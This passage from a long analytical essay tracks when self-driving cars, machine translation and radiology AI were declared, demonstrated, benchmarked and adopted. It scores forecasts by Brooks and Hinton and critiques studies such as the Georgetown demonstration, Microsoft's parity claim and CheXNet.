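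A robotaxi service that operates in a city can cover only a small part of it. The Last Driver License Holder's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026) lists service areas as of September that range from about 350 square miles around Phoenix to 50 in Houston, which has an area of about 640 square miles. The service areas are growing quickly, though. In one week of October, Waymo began adding nearly 250 square miles across five regions (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

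California is the best place to track the service because its regulator publishes the numbers. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, its busiest month yet and 50% more than in September 2025. Over the quarter as a whole, however, rides fell by 3% from the previous quarter while miles rose by 18%, and the share of miles driven without a passenger rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, or may have been driving in new areas to prepare for service there. Waymo had also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July, after several safety incidents.

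The case for driverless taxis depends on saving the driver's wages. A car that drives half its miles without a passenger reduces that saving, as does the cost of the people who support it. Waymo has staff who advise cars remotely, and it pays gig workers about $20 a time for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

Tesla's service is much smaller. It covers eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), and Tesla says it has more than 1,000 Cybercabs, two-seat taxis with no steering wheel or pedals, in Texas. Levin's *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* reports that Tesla plans to sell "a few" to the public in December 2026, but that they will work only inside mapped zones and that Tesla has not finished the software owners would need. At the meeting where he predicted driverless Teslas everywhere on Earth, Musk also said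 that most Cybercabs would stay in Tesla's own fleet.

Far more people pay Tesla for driver assistance than for driverless rides. 凤凰网's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026) reports 1.7 million paying users of its driver assistance. These customers have to watch the road, so they do not count towards first paid use or broad use of self-driving, however good the software has become.

China has services on a similar scale to Waymo's. The largest, Baidu's Apollo Go, reported 250,000 driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025. Pony.ai and WeRide run smaller fleets in several Chinese cities, and both have expanded abroad.

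### How far from broad use

Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, and self-driving cars would need to drive a tenth of that to be in broad use. Waymo had at least 2,100 cars in California in September, so they averaged at most about 63,000 miles each a year at the third-quarter rate. If all 4,000 of Waymo's cars drove that much, they would cover about 250 million miles a year, or 0.008% of the American total. Excluding miles driven without passengers halves the share to 0.004%.

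Doing a tenth of American driving would take about 5.2 million such cars, 260 times as many as Waymo hopes to have at the end of 2027. If the fleet then kept growing fivefold every year, it would reach that size in the middle of 2031. Few complex machines have spread that fast. Brooks describes the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket as very high for any complex technology, at 38% a year for eight years. At that rate, the fleet would reach 5.2 million cars around 2045.

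The answer would be different if the field were defined as ride-hailing within San Francisco, where Waymo probably already provides more than a tenth of trips. But the promises of the 2010s were about driving in general, where broad use is still a long way off.

### Scoring the sceptic

Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018, when most of the industry expected driverless cars within about three years. Most of his predictions take the form "no earlier than" a given year. He has scored them every January since. The last column of the table gives an independent score, which sometimes differs from his.

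| Prediction for the US | No earlier than | Position in December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 | Just wrong, if suburbs count |
| A freeway lane only for driverless cars | 2021 | None | Right |
| Such taxis in 10 major cities, in cars that people also drive themselves | 2025 | Waymo passed 10 cities in 2026, without the dual use | Right |
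| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | About 15 metropolitan areas | Probably right |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within a limited area | 2032 | Waymo offered something very close in San Francisco by 2024 | Wrong by about eight years |

This is a much better record than that of the executives, whose expired forecasts all failed. In 2019, when Musk promised a million cars, Brooks also correctly predicted that Tesla would have no truly driverless taxis at the end of 2020.

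But a "no earlier than" forecast is easy to get right, because it fails only if the event comes early and counts as correct even if the event never comes. Brooks correctly forecast that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027, although he now thinks the forecast was wildly optimistic. He also set one deadline, predicting that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and he admits that this forecast is in grave danger of failing.

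The dispute over the 2032 prediction is about what "driverless" means. Brooks agrees that Waymo's service in San Francisco looks and feels like the one he described, but he does not count it, because people help the cars remotely. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he complains that the industry promised cars that would drive themselves and delivered cars with three separate crews of human helpers.

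He has a point about what the industry promised. But within its service areas, Waymo meets all three conditions of his own test for Tesla in 2019: no safety driver, passengers from the public who choose the destination and pay, and ordinary streets with ordinary traffic. Remote help is also less frequent than he supposed. In January 2026 he wrote that people believed it happened every few miles. In the Californian data for the third quarter, cars stopped for remote help 161,824 times, which is once every 206 miles or about four times per 100 rides. That count may leave out help that cars received without stopping, but the helpers are clearly not driving the cars.

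Brooks relaxed the definition for the 50-city prediction, which made it harder for him to be right. In the summer of 2026, eighteen months before the deadline, he declared it correct, reasoning that Waymo would reach ten cities that year and could not then grow fivefold in the time left. Waymo had passed ten by September and now needs to grow a little more than threefold to reach 50. It needs less growth if cities within a metropolitan area count separately, since the Phoenix area alone includes several of the country's 100 biggest. Brooks will probably still be right, but by a smaller margin than he expected.

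His more recent judgements have been too pessimistic. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service" and that taxis without steering wheels were years from realistic deployment. Ehsan reports that Cybercabs began operating in Austin that September. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) made a similar mistake when it described sceptics of robotaxis as "ultimately validated" after regulators took Cruise off the road. Waymo kept operating, and less than three years later it was giving about 51,000 rides a day in California.

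### What driving was a sign of

People also treated driving as a sign of progress toward general intelligence. Etzioni accepts it as a warning sign, though he rejects games. In 2019 Brooks set out an argument that used driving as a reason not to expect human-level AI soon. On this argument, a machine with human-level intelligence could drive a car, so human-level AI cannot arrive before self-driving does. Urmson, who knew the technology as well as anyone, was saying that driverless cars would take another 30 to 50 years. The conclusion was that human-level AI must be at least that far away.

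The logic is valid, but Urmson's figure of 30 to 50 years does not fit it, because that was his forecast for driverless cars to spread across the roads. As a reader of the blog pointed out, Urmson also expected small deployments within five years, and Waymo's began seventeen months after the post. Brooks replied that Urmson's longer period was for cars that could drive anywhere, without limits on area or weather. Even so, a forecast of when a technology will be widely used cannot set a minimum for how long the capability will take to arrive.

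The first premise is also weaker than it looks, because it holds only if "human-level" includes seeing and reacting in real time, at least as reliably as a person, when lives are at stake. Since 2019, general-purpose language models have taken on a great deal of office work, programming and research, while driverless cars were still spreading through about a dozen cities. People who waited for self-driving before worrying about those effects got no warning of them.

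The successes are hard to interpret as signs of general intelligence because Waymo reached the public with detailed maps, limited territory, expensive sensors and people on call. These were sensible ways to make a taxi safe, and they let the company deploy driverless cars without first building a machine that could cope with anything a human driver can. The arrival of driverless taxis is therefore weaker evidence about general intelligence than people expected in 2000, and their lateness is weaker evidence than Brooks thought in 2019.

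### The five dates

In the dates below, the 2005 desert race counts as the demonstration because the vehicles faced no traffic, although DARPA rather than the makers chose the course. The 2007 race counts as the benchmark. Neither race measured safety, and no agreed test of safe driving has replaced them. The date of first paid use is when Waymo opened its service to the public. Its staff help cars when needed but do not supervise each ride.

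| Date | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|
| Declared | October 2000 |
| Demonstrated | October 2005 |
| Benchmark passed | November 2007 |
| First paid use | October 2020 |
| Broad use | |

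## Machine translation

People were relying on machine translation decades before any system could match a professional translator. Driverless cars, by contrast, passed their benchmark thirteen years before the public could ride in one.

Machine translation was first demonstrated publicly on 7 January 1954 at IBM's headquarters in New York. An operator who knew no Russian typed in Russian sentences, and an IBM 701 computer printed English versions almost at once. The New York Times put the story on its front page. Léon Dostert of Georgetown University, who had organised the demonstration with IBM, presented it as a sign of progress towards working translation. Newspapers quoted him as forecasting that machines might be translating in important fields "five, perhaps three, years hence".

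### How the sentences hid the difficulty

The system had six rules and a dictionary of about 250 Russian stems and endings. Hutchins (2004) explains in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* that each dictionary entry had one or two English equivalents and a set of number codes. The codes determined which rule the program applied. Following that rule, the program checked the codes of a neighbouring entry before choosing an equivalent or changing the word order. For example, the stem *ugl-* could mean "coal" or "angle". The program chose "angle" if the next entry was the ending *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*. The ending *-a* also supplied the word "of", which another rule moved in front of the noun to give "of angle".

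The linguists chose the sentences while they wrote the rules, so they could leave out whatever the rules could not handle. None of the sentences was a question, contained a negative or joined two clauses, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Russian has no words for "the" and "a", so a translator has to work out where English needs them, but the English translations of these sentences needed very few. The Russian preposition *k* has many possible translations, but the dictionary listed only two.

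Most of the 60 or so sentences were about organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They prepare TNT out of coal". With a bigger dictionary, the same rules could have translated more sentences of this kind. About 20 covered other subjects, including law and military affairs. These impressed the journalists most but were the least general part of the system, because the team had designed dictionary entries and codes specifically for them.

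A team could have staged the 1954 Georgetown demonstration whether working translation was five years away or fifty, so it gave almost no evidence of which was true. Other researchers in the field dismissed it at the time. When Georgetown began full-scale research in 1956, with money from the CIA, the group studied the coding used in the demonstration for a few months and then abandoned it.

### The ALPAC report

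By 1964 the government agencies funding the research had begun to worry about the lack of progress, and they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). ALPAC (1966) assessed the need for translation and compared machines with human translators. It concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much, and that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect" of a useful system. Nelson (1967), covering the report for *Science*, wrote that the committee was too sceptical to advocate any more spending on research. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, writes that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years and made interest in the subject almost shameful.

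ALPAC was right that Dostert's forecast had failed, but one of its main arguments was unsound. The 1954 team had picked its own sentences, whereas Georgetown's later systems had to translate whatever text their users gave them. The committee pointed out that the 1954 translations had needed no editing, while the later ones did. The 1954 demonstration had first raised hopes too high, and this comparison then made real progress look like decline.

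The committee also took a narrow view of what was useful. The US Air Force, the US atomic energy authority and its European counterpart, Euratom, were already running translation systems. The translations were disappointing in quality, but they satisfied many readers who needed information quickly.

### From rules to free translation online

Researchers wrote translation rules by hand throughout the 1950s and 1960s. The field revived in the 1980s, and Hutchins's *Machine Translation* traces its later move to methods based on large collections of text. A statistical system compares millions of sentences with their human translations and learns which words and phrases tend to correspond. Google Translate, which used this method, opened to the public for free in 2006 and became available as a phone app in 2010.

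Neural networks became the main method of machine translation in the mid-2010s. A neural system encodes the whole sentence as a set of numbers and then generates the translation a word at a time. The translations were much more fluent than those of earlier systems, which made mistakes harder to notice. In 2016 Google's researchers wrote that on some test sets their system was approaching the accuracy of average bilingual translators.

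### Microsoft's claim of human parity

Microsoft went further in March 2018, when *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue et al., 2018) reported that a system combining nine neural models had equalled professional translators. Microsoft tested the system on news from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), whose yearly contest is the field's main benchmark. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The machine's translations averaged 69.0 and the professionals' 68.5.

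"Parity" meant that a significance test found no difference between the two sets of scores. Such a test can miss a real difference when the ratings are too few or too noisy, so careless raters make parity easier to reach. Microsoft had at least 1,827 ratings of each system, which was probably enough.

The result also depended on which human translators the machine had to equal. The contest's own human translation of the same news scored 62.1, well below the machine's score. Hassan and colleagues knew that this translation contained errors, so they had commissioned a better one.

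Hassan and colleagues did not claim that the result would hold for other languages or kinds of text. The result also did not apply to the translation tools people were using. In the same ratings, Microsoft's public service scored 56.0 and Google Translate 54.1.

### What the raters could not see

Microsoft released its data, and two groups re-examined the claim within months. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found that half of the "Chinese" sentences were originally written in English. The contest's organisers had translated them into Chinese, and Microsoft's system was translating them back. Translators tend to simplify, so these sentences were easier to translate than ordinary Chinese. The vocabulary in the half written by Chinese journalists was about 13% more varied on one measure.

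Toral and colleagues asked two professional translators and three bilingual researchers to rank the translations, showing them each sentence with its neighbours. The human translation ranked significantly higher than Microsoft's on text originally written in Chinese, but the two did not differ significantly on text originally written in English. The professionals saw a wider gap between the human and machine translations than the researchers did, and agreed with each other more often.

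They also split Microsoft's ratings by the language each sentence was originally written in. For sentences originally in Chinese, the human translations scored about 5 points higher than the machine's. This is the most damaging result for the parity claim because it comes from Microsoft's own raters and method.

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) used only articles originally written in Chinese and recruited professional translators who averaged nearly 14 years' experience. Four of them compared the human and machine versions for accuracy, sometimes as single sentences and sometimes as whole articles. With single sentences, they preferred the machine 103 times and the human 86 times, a difference that could easily be chance. With whole articles, they preferred the human 104 times and the machine 74 times. Even professional translators therefore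 needed to see the whole text to detect the difference.

One of the articles, only six sentences long, shows why. It was about a new app, which the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. A rater who sees only the sentence containing "WeChat Move" has little reason to object, since that is a plausible name for an app. Someone reading the whole article would struggle to tell that the three names refer to the same app. Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it could have kept the name consistent only by luck.

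Both studies were small, and their raters often disagreed with each other. But they used different methods and both found that human translators were still better on this test, so the parity claim was premature.

### Quality in 2025 and 2026

The WMT contest has since corrected both faults. In 2025 its organisers used only texts in their original language, and raters saw each passage within its document. The organisers also chose harder texts where they had enough available. For most languages, raters marked every error they found and then gave each passage a score out of 100.

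Machines did far better on this stricter test than in 2018. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 16 language pairs, 15 of which included a human translation. The best machine equalled or beat the human translators in ten of those 15. Ten systems scored higher than the humans in translation from English to Chinese. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine or tied for best in 14 of the 16 pairs.

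The human translations came from professional agencies, but Kocmi and colleagues note that they may have contained errors. They had also been edited less than a sworn translation or a published novel would be. The results show that machines can match the ordinary agency work that most customers buy.

Human translators were still significantly better in five language pairs: from English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, and from Japanese into Chinese. The gap was widest in Icelandic, where the human translation scored 87.5 and Gemini's scored 77.6. When asked for Egyptian Arabic, many systems produced standard written Arabic instead.

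Translation quality varies widely among languages with little training text. In Bhojpuri, an Indian language, Gemini scored 94.9 and the professional human translators 92.6. In Maasai, spoken in Kenya, Gemini scored 9.8 and the humans 9.6, and many systems wrote Swahili by mistake. The human score is so low that the translation or the rating was probably faulty, and the Maasai raters hardly agreed with one another. Gemini's slightly higher score there shouldn't count as human parity.

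Surprisingly, literary texts received the highest scores. But the English text was an amateur story from a fan fiction site, and the organisers had too few stories to select for difficulty. Because scores were based on marked errors, a correct translation could also score well even if it lost the author's voice. One researcher tried to measure style by marking unusually natural, idiomatic passages in 40 documents translated into Serbian. These made up about 4% of the words in the human translation and 3.5% in Gemini's. GemTrans, a mid-ranked system, had the most, at 5.7%, but it also had many errors. This was one person's judgement of a small sample, but it gives little support to the idea that only humans translate idiomatically.

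Test designers are now struggling to keep up with the best systems. *North Small Translate* (2026), a technical report from the AI company Cohere, calls an older test mostly "solved" and the 2026 WMT test significantly harder. The 2026 contest also added small languages such as Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi (Kocmi, 2026, *WMT26 General MT shared task*).

An automatic ranking of the 2026 entries suggests a new role for people as editors of translations. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), the best average rank went to translations that people had post-edited, meaning that they corrected a draft, usually one made by a machine. Translations that people wrote from scratch ranked in the middle. Because the ranking was automatic, only human raters can settle whether the post-edited translations were better.

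### Translators' jobs and pay

Machine translation began to affect translators long before it could match them. In a 2025 study, the Oxford economic historians Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became an app in 2010. Translator employment did worse in places where more people used the app. This comparison could mislead if, for example, places where translators were already losing work also took up the app faster. The study therefore also used an instrumental variable, a statistical method that tries to isolate differences in app use unrelated to the local market for translators, and the result held. VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025), a summary of the research, reports that better machine translation also reduced demand for foreign language skills in other jobs.

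National trends fit this account. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that growth in the number of translators and interpreters almost stopped around 2010. Their pay, relative to the economy-wide average, peaked at about the same time and then began to fall. More recently, the number of translators has also been falling. The early effect was therefore mostly on new work and on what clients would pay, so someone looking for layoffs could easily miss it.

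The translation industry as a whole has not shrunk in the same way. *Five Ways AI Reshaped the Translation Industry in 2025*, by the trade publication Slator, reports that traditional language services contracted by 2% while language technology companies grew by 12%. Slator concludes that AI reorganised demand without reducing it. That may be true of total spending, but translators benefit little when money moves from translation agencies to software companies.

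Courts and hospitals are likely to keep human translators for longer. In a news story republished by the AI Incident Database, Frey predicted that regulated industries where precise language matters would probably still need people. A system with a good average score can still make a serious mistake in a witness statement or a dosage, and a patient who needs a translation usually cannot check it against the original. In the 2025 contest, even the best system for a language often scored below 90 on individual passages.

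### Use came before parity

Millions of people were already using machine translation when Microsoft announced human parity in 2018. Hassan and colleagues found that crowd workers hired to translate text often ran it through an online translation service first, so some supposedly human translations were partly machine-generated.

People used machine translation before it matched human translators because they seldom needed that quality. Someone looking at a foreign web page usually had a choice between a free machine translation and none. A clumsy translation was good enough to get the gist, and a mistake rarely did much harm. A driverless taxi, by contrast, has to be very reliable before it can carry passengers, because a single mistake can kill someone.

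Human parity came too late to signal broad use of machine translation or trouble in the translation profession. Translators' relative pay began to fall about eight years before Microsoft claimed parity and about fifteen years before the 2025 results. ALPAC's comparison of cost and speed was more relevant to jobs, because clients care about price as well as quality. But the committee made this comparison only once, in the 1960s, and it needed repeating as the technology improved.

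In the dates below, the milestone is human-quality translation. The 1954 sentences count as the demonstration because the English needed no editing. The benchmark date applies to most of the language pairs in the 2025 contest, and is close to when researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to translate as well as a fluent amateur. First paid use means use by the government bodies that relied on early systems. Nobody counts all the words that people and machines translate, so the date of broad use is an estimate based on when the effects on translators began to show.

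| Date | Machine translation |
|---|---|
| Declared | January 1954 |
| Demonstrated | January 1954 |
| Benchmark passed | By November 2025 |
| First paid use | By 1964 |
| Broad use | About 2010 (estimate) |

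## Radiology and medical diagnosis

Software began to match radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, in published tests in 2017, but the number of radiologists and their pay have kept rising. Translators' relative pay, by contrast, began to fall years before a machine could match their work.

The best-known forecast about radiologists came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize. In late 2016, he told a machine learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The New Republic quotes him as then adding, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already". The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on stage disagreed and that the argument seemed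 compelling.

Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction was about a technology that Hinton understood better than almost anyone, but the advice also depended on what radiologists do all day and how many scans doctors would order, which he knew much less about.

In May 2025, Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. This is a better defence of his prediction than of his advice to stop training radiologists, which made sense only if they did little besides analyse images.

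Hinton went further in June 2026, calling it "a bad prediction" in Big Technology's interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He explained that doctors order more scans when scans become cheaper to read. He also said he had based his idea of the job on a former student who became a radiologist because he did not particularly like people, and who only interpreted scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually. He now remembers predicting that radiologists would stop reading scans within about five years, which is a claim about use, but his 2016 statement was about whether AI would read scans better than radiologists.

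### What CheXNet measured

A year after Hinton's remark, a team at Stanford University seemed to have proved him right. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, described a neural network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". They trained it on images from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays. To test it, they asked four Stanford radiologists with 4 to 28 years' experience to label 420 other images from the collection.

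The team used the readers' own answers as the answer key. They compared CheXNet with each radiologist in turn, and each radiologist with the other three and with CheXNet. Every comparison produced an F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the images a reader called pneumonia the key also called pneumonia) with recall (how many of the key's pneumonia images the reader found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

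CheXNet averaged 0.435 and the radiologists 0.387, a statistically significant difference. One of the four radiologists beat CheXNet, with 0.442.

Perfect agreement would give a score of 1, so scores of about 0.4 show that the radiologists often disagreed. This makes the result hard to interpret, because a reader who makes typical judgments will agree with colleagues more often than one who makes unusual judgments, even if the typical reader is no better at telling who is ill. CheXNet could have scored above the radiologists' average for this reason. Neither the radiologists nor CheXNet had the patient's history or a side view of the chest, although doctors use both.

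The training images had a different fault, which was that their labels were often wrong. Software had assigned the labels by searching radiologists' written reports for keywords. The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner checked 50 images for each label and reported in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019) that the pneumonia label was correct for 60% of the images on a lenient reading and 50% on a stricter one. The emphysema label was correct for only 14%, because the software had mostly picked up air trapped under the skin, which has a similar name to the lung disease. CheXNet scored highest on emphysema of the 14 conditions in the collection, with 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it had probably become very good at spotting air under the skin. These errors do not affect the answer key for the pneumonia comparison, which came from new labels by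 the four radiologists.

CheXNet's method also did worse at new hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt the network and trained it on X-rays from two hospital systems. On the same scale, it scored 0.931 on new images from those two systems but 0.815 on images from a third. About 34% of the images from one of the training systems showed pneumonia, against 1% from the other. A network could also tell which of the two an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. A rule based only on the hospital scored 0.861. Much of the 0.931 may therefore have come from recognising the hospital.

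Networks trained at a single hospital system showed no significant drop in performance at the third, but that system had only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to detect a modest drop.

Later systems have worked better in new settings. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 study of about 116,000 mammograms (breast X-rays), found that the AI system it tested performed consistently across five screening services. The system detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first radiologist to read each scan. It would also have called back 6.5% of women for further tests, compared with 5.5% for the first radiologist.

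### The rest of the job

Even a perfect score on the pneumonia test would have covered a small part of what a radiologist does.

| Part of the job | Did CheXNet's comparison with radiologists cover it? |
|---|---|
| Reviewing requests for scans and choosing how to carry them out | No |
| Overseeing the examination | No |
| Finding pneumonia on a frontal chest X-ray | Yes |
| Finding anything else on the same image | No |
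| Interpreting other kinds of scan | No |
| Explaining results to doctors and patients | No |
| Hands-on procedures guided by images | No |
| Teaching | No |

Diagnosis takes about a third of a radiologist's time, according to an article by Deena Mousa that Gans quotes. If software took over all of it and the other work for each scan took as long as before, each radiologist could handle 1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1.5 times as many scans. Hospitals would then need a third fewer radiologists if the number of scans stayed the same, or the same number of radiologists if scans rose by half. So a machine that fully met Hinton's prediction would still have left most radiologists employed.

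The radiologist Charles Kahn told The New York Times, for *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, that AI tools "for the most part look for one thing". A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest share of a day's work.

The products are becoming broader. In September 2026 the company DeepHealth received clearance to sell chest X-ray software that detects and locates suspected abnormalities (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). The software is built on a foundation model, a large network that developers can adapt to many tasks. Software from another company, Harrison.ai, drafts whole reports. The US regulator gave it a "breakthrough" designation in November, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation is not permission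 to sell the software.

Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the CheXNet work, has since named a more demanding milestone. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), he looks ahead to systems that can manage "the breadth of tasks a senior medical resident handles" and adds, "We're not there yet". Reaching that milestone would be much better evidence of real capability than detecting pneumonia, because it covers far more of the job.

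### More software and more radiologists

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,524 medical devices that use AI by the end of March 2026. Of these, 1,164 were for radiology, according to RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors*. The total had passed 1,600 by September, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Hinton guessed in June that there were about a hundred systems for interpreting scans, so he seems to have underestimated how far his own prediction had come true.

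FDA clearance allows a company to sell a product but does not show how many radiology departments use it or whether patients benefit. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that researchers searched for registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, and found them for only 0.3% of the cleared radiology tools.

The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota uses more than 250 AI models, according to The Decoder. Its radiology staff grew by 55% after 2016, to 400, as Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports. Mayo is large and famous, so this growth may reflect patients and staff moving there from elsewhere.

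National figures show the same trend. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an economist's estimate that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. Their average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice, the country would now be short of several thousand more radiologists.

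The headline of *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) refers to a shortage of 600 staff in the San Francisco Bay Area, but these are technologists, who operate the scanners, not radiologists. This shortage fits Hinton's later explanation that demand for scans has grown. An ageing population and wider insurance coverage have also added to demand, so we cannot tell from the employment figures how much work AI has saved.

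AI matched radiologists at reading X-rays in 2017, at least for pneumonia, but this did not mean that radiologists would soon be unnecessary. The profession was still growing when Hinton's fallback deadline of ten years passed in late 2026. His narrower prediction is harder to score because he never said which scans or radiologists he meant. AI is better than a single radiologist at finding cancer on mammograms, but Rajpurkar's comment suggests that it cannot yet do the full range of a radiologist's reading.

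Radiologists are a poor guide to how AI will affect other occupations. Gans argues that their success should make us more confident that AI will not displace people, since some had called them "a canary in a coal mine" for jobs at risk from AI. But radiologists had several protections that other workers lack, including fast-growing demand, many duties besides reading scans, and public insurers that pay only if a doctor does the final reading. Translators had fewer protections and fared worse. Hinton expects call-centre workers to fare badly too, because cheaper calls will not lead customers to make many more of them.

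### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence on what AI adds to image reading comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden's national breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard reading or reading with AI. In the AI group, software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them spot possible cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in *The Lancet*.

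| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI therefore helped radiologists find more cancers with no more false alarms. An interim analysis had also found that radiologists had to do 44% fewer readings, according to ecancer. That analysis covered the first 80,033 women, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the increase in cancers found was not yet statistically significant.

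The trial's main outcome, shown in the last row of the table, was the rate of cancers that appear between screenings. These are often cancers that screening missed, and they tend to be more dangerous. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Chance could easily explain the difference, so ecancer's report that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" is too strong. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI if they could rule out a rise of more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that standard.

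The percentages also don't show how the improvement came about. They imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76. But only 11 fewer women in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed between screenings (82 against 93), so most of the extra cancers would not have been found before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or some may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm, and the trial's two years of follow-up are too short to determine which.

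Radiologists still read every scan in the trial. The software saved work mainly by making a second reading unnecessary, so it would save much less in a country like the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

### Systems that interview patients

Etzioni's proposed warning signs for advanced AI include AI doctors, and reading images is only a small step towards one. Systems that question a patient and suggest a diagnosis are closer, but until recently almost all their impressive results came from simulations. Google's AMIE equalled or beat primary care doctors in text conversations with actors playing patients. In 2025, Microsoft tested its diagnostic system on published case reports, using software that revealed each finding on request.

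Google has tested a newer version of AMIE with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 people with urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before the appointment, while a doctor watched and could stop the conversation. No doctor had to stop one, though one corrected AMIE when it placed a patient's past surgery in the future.

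The researchers compared AMIE's suggested diagnoses with the final diagnosis in each patient's records eight weeks after the appointment. For the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE's first suggestion was right in 56% of cases, and its list of up to seven included the right diagnosis in 90%. Other doctors, who did not know which plans came from AMIE, rated its diagnoses and the safety of its treatment plans about as highly as those of the patients' own doctors, but they rated the patients' doctors' plans as more practical and better value.

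The 90% figure probably overstates AMIE's accuracy. In 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, so AMIE was scored against a doctor's judgement. The patients' doctors had received AMIE's list before the appointment, and any doctor persuaded by it would have made AMIE look more accurate. The list may also have improved the doctors' own diagnoses, which makes the comparison between them and AMIE less informative. But AMIE did almost as well when a test had confirmed the diagnosis, so the list's influence on doctors can't explain most of its success.

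The patients were also easier cases than a typical clinic's. The study left out emergencies, pregnancy and mental health problems, and every patient had to use a computer and have English as their main language. The study shows that AMIE can take a useful history from a real patient under supervision, but not how often it would miss something serious without supervision, because 100 conversations are too few to reveal a rare mistake.

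### The five dates

The dates below are for reading scans as well as a radiologist. CheXNet counts as the demonstration because its makers chose the task and the test. The benchmark date applies only to mammograms. The date for first paid use is when Swedish screening began to rely on AI to decide which scans needed a second radiologist, though paid use may have begun earlier. The date for broad use is blank because broad use would require software to read at least a tenth of scans in a radiologist's place. Counting software that only assists radiologists would give an earlier date, but that date can't be worked out from the number of cleared products.

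| Date | Radiology |
|---|---|
| Declared | Late 2016 |
| Demonstrated | November 2017 |
| Benchmark passed | By 2026 (mammograms only) |
| First paid use | By April 2021 |
| Broad use | |

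## The bar exam

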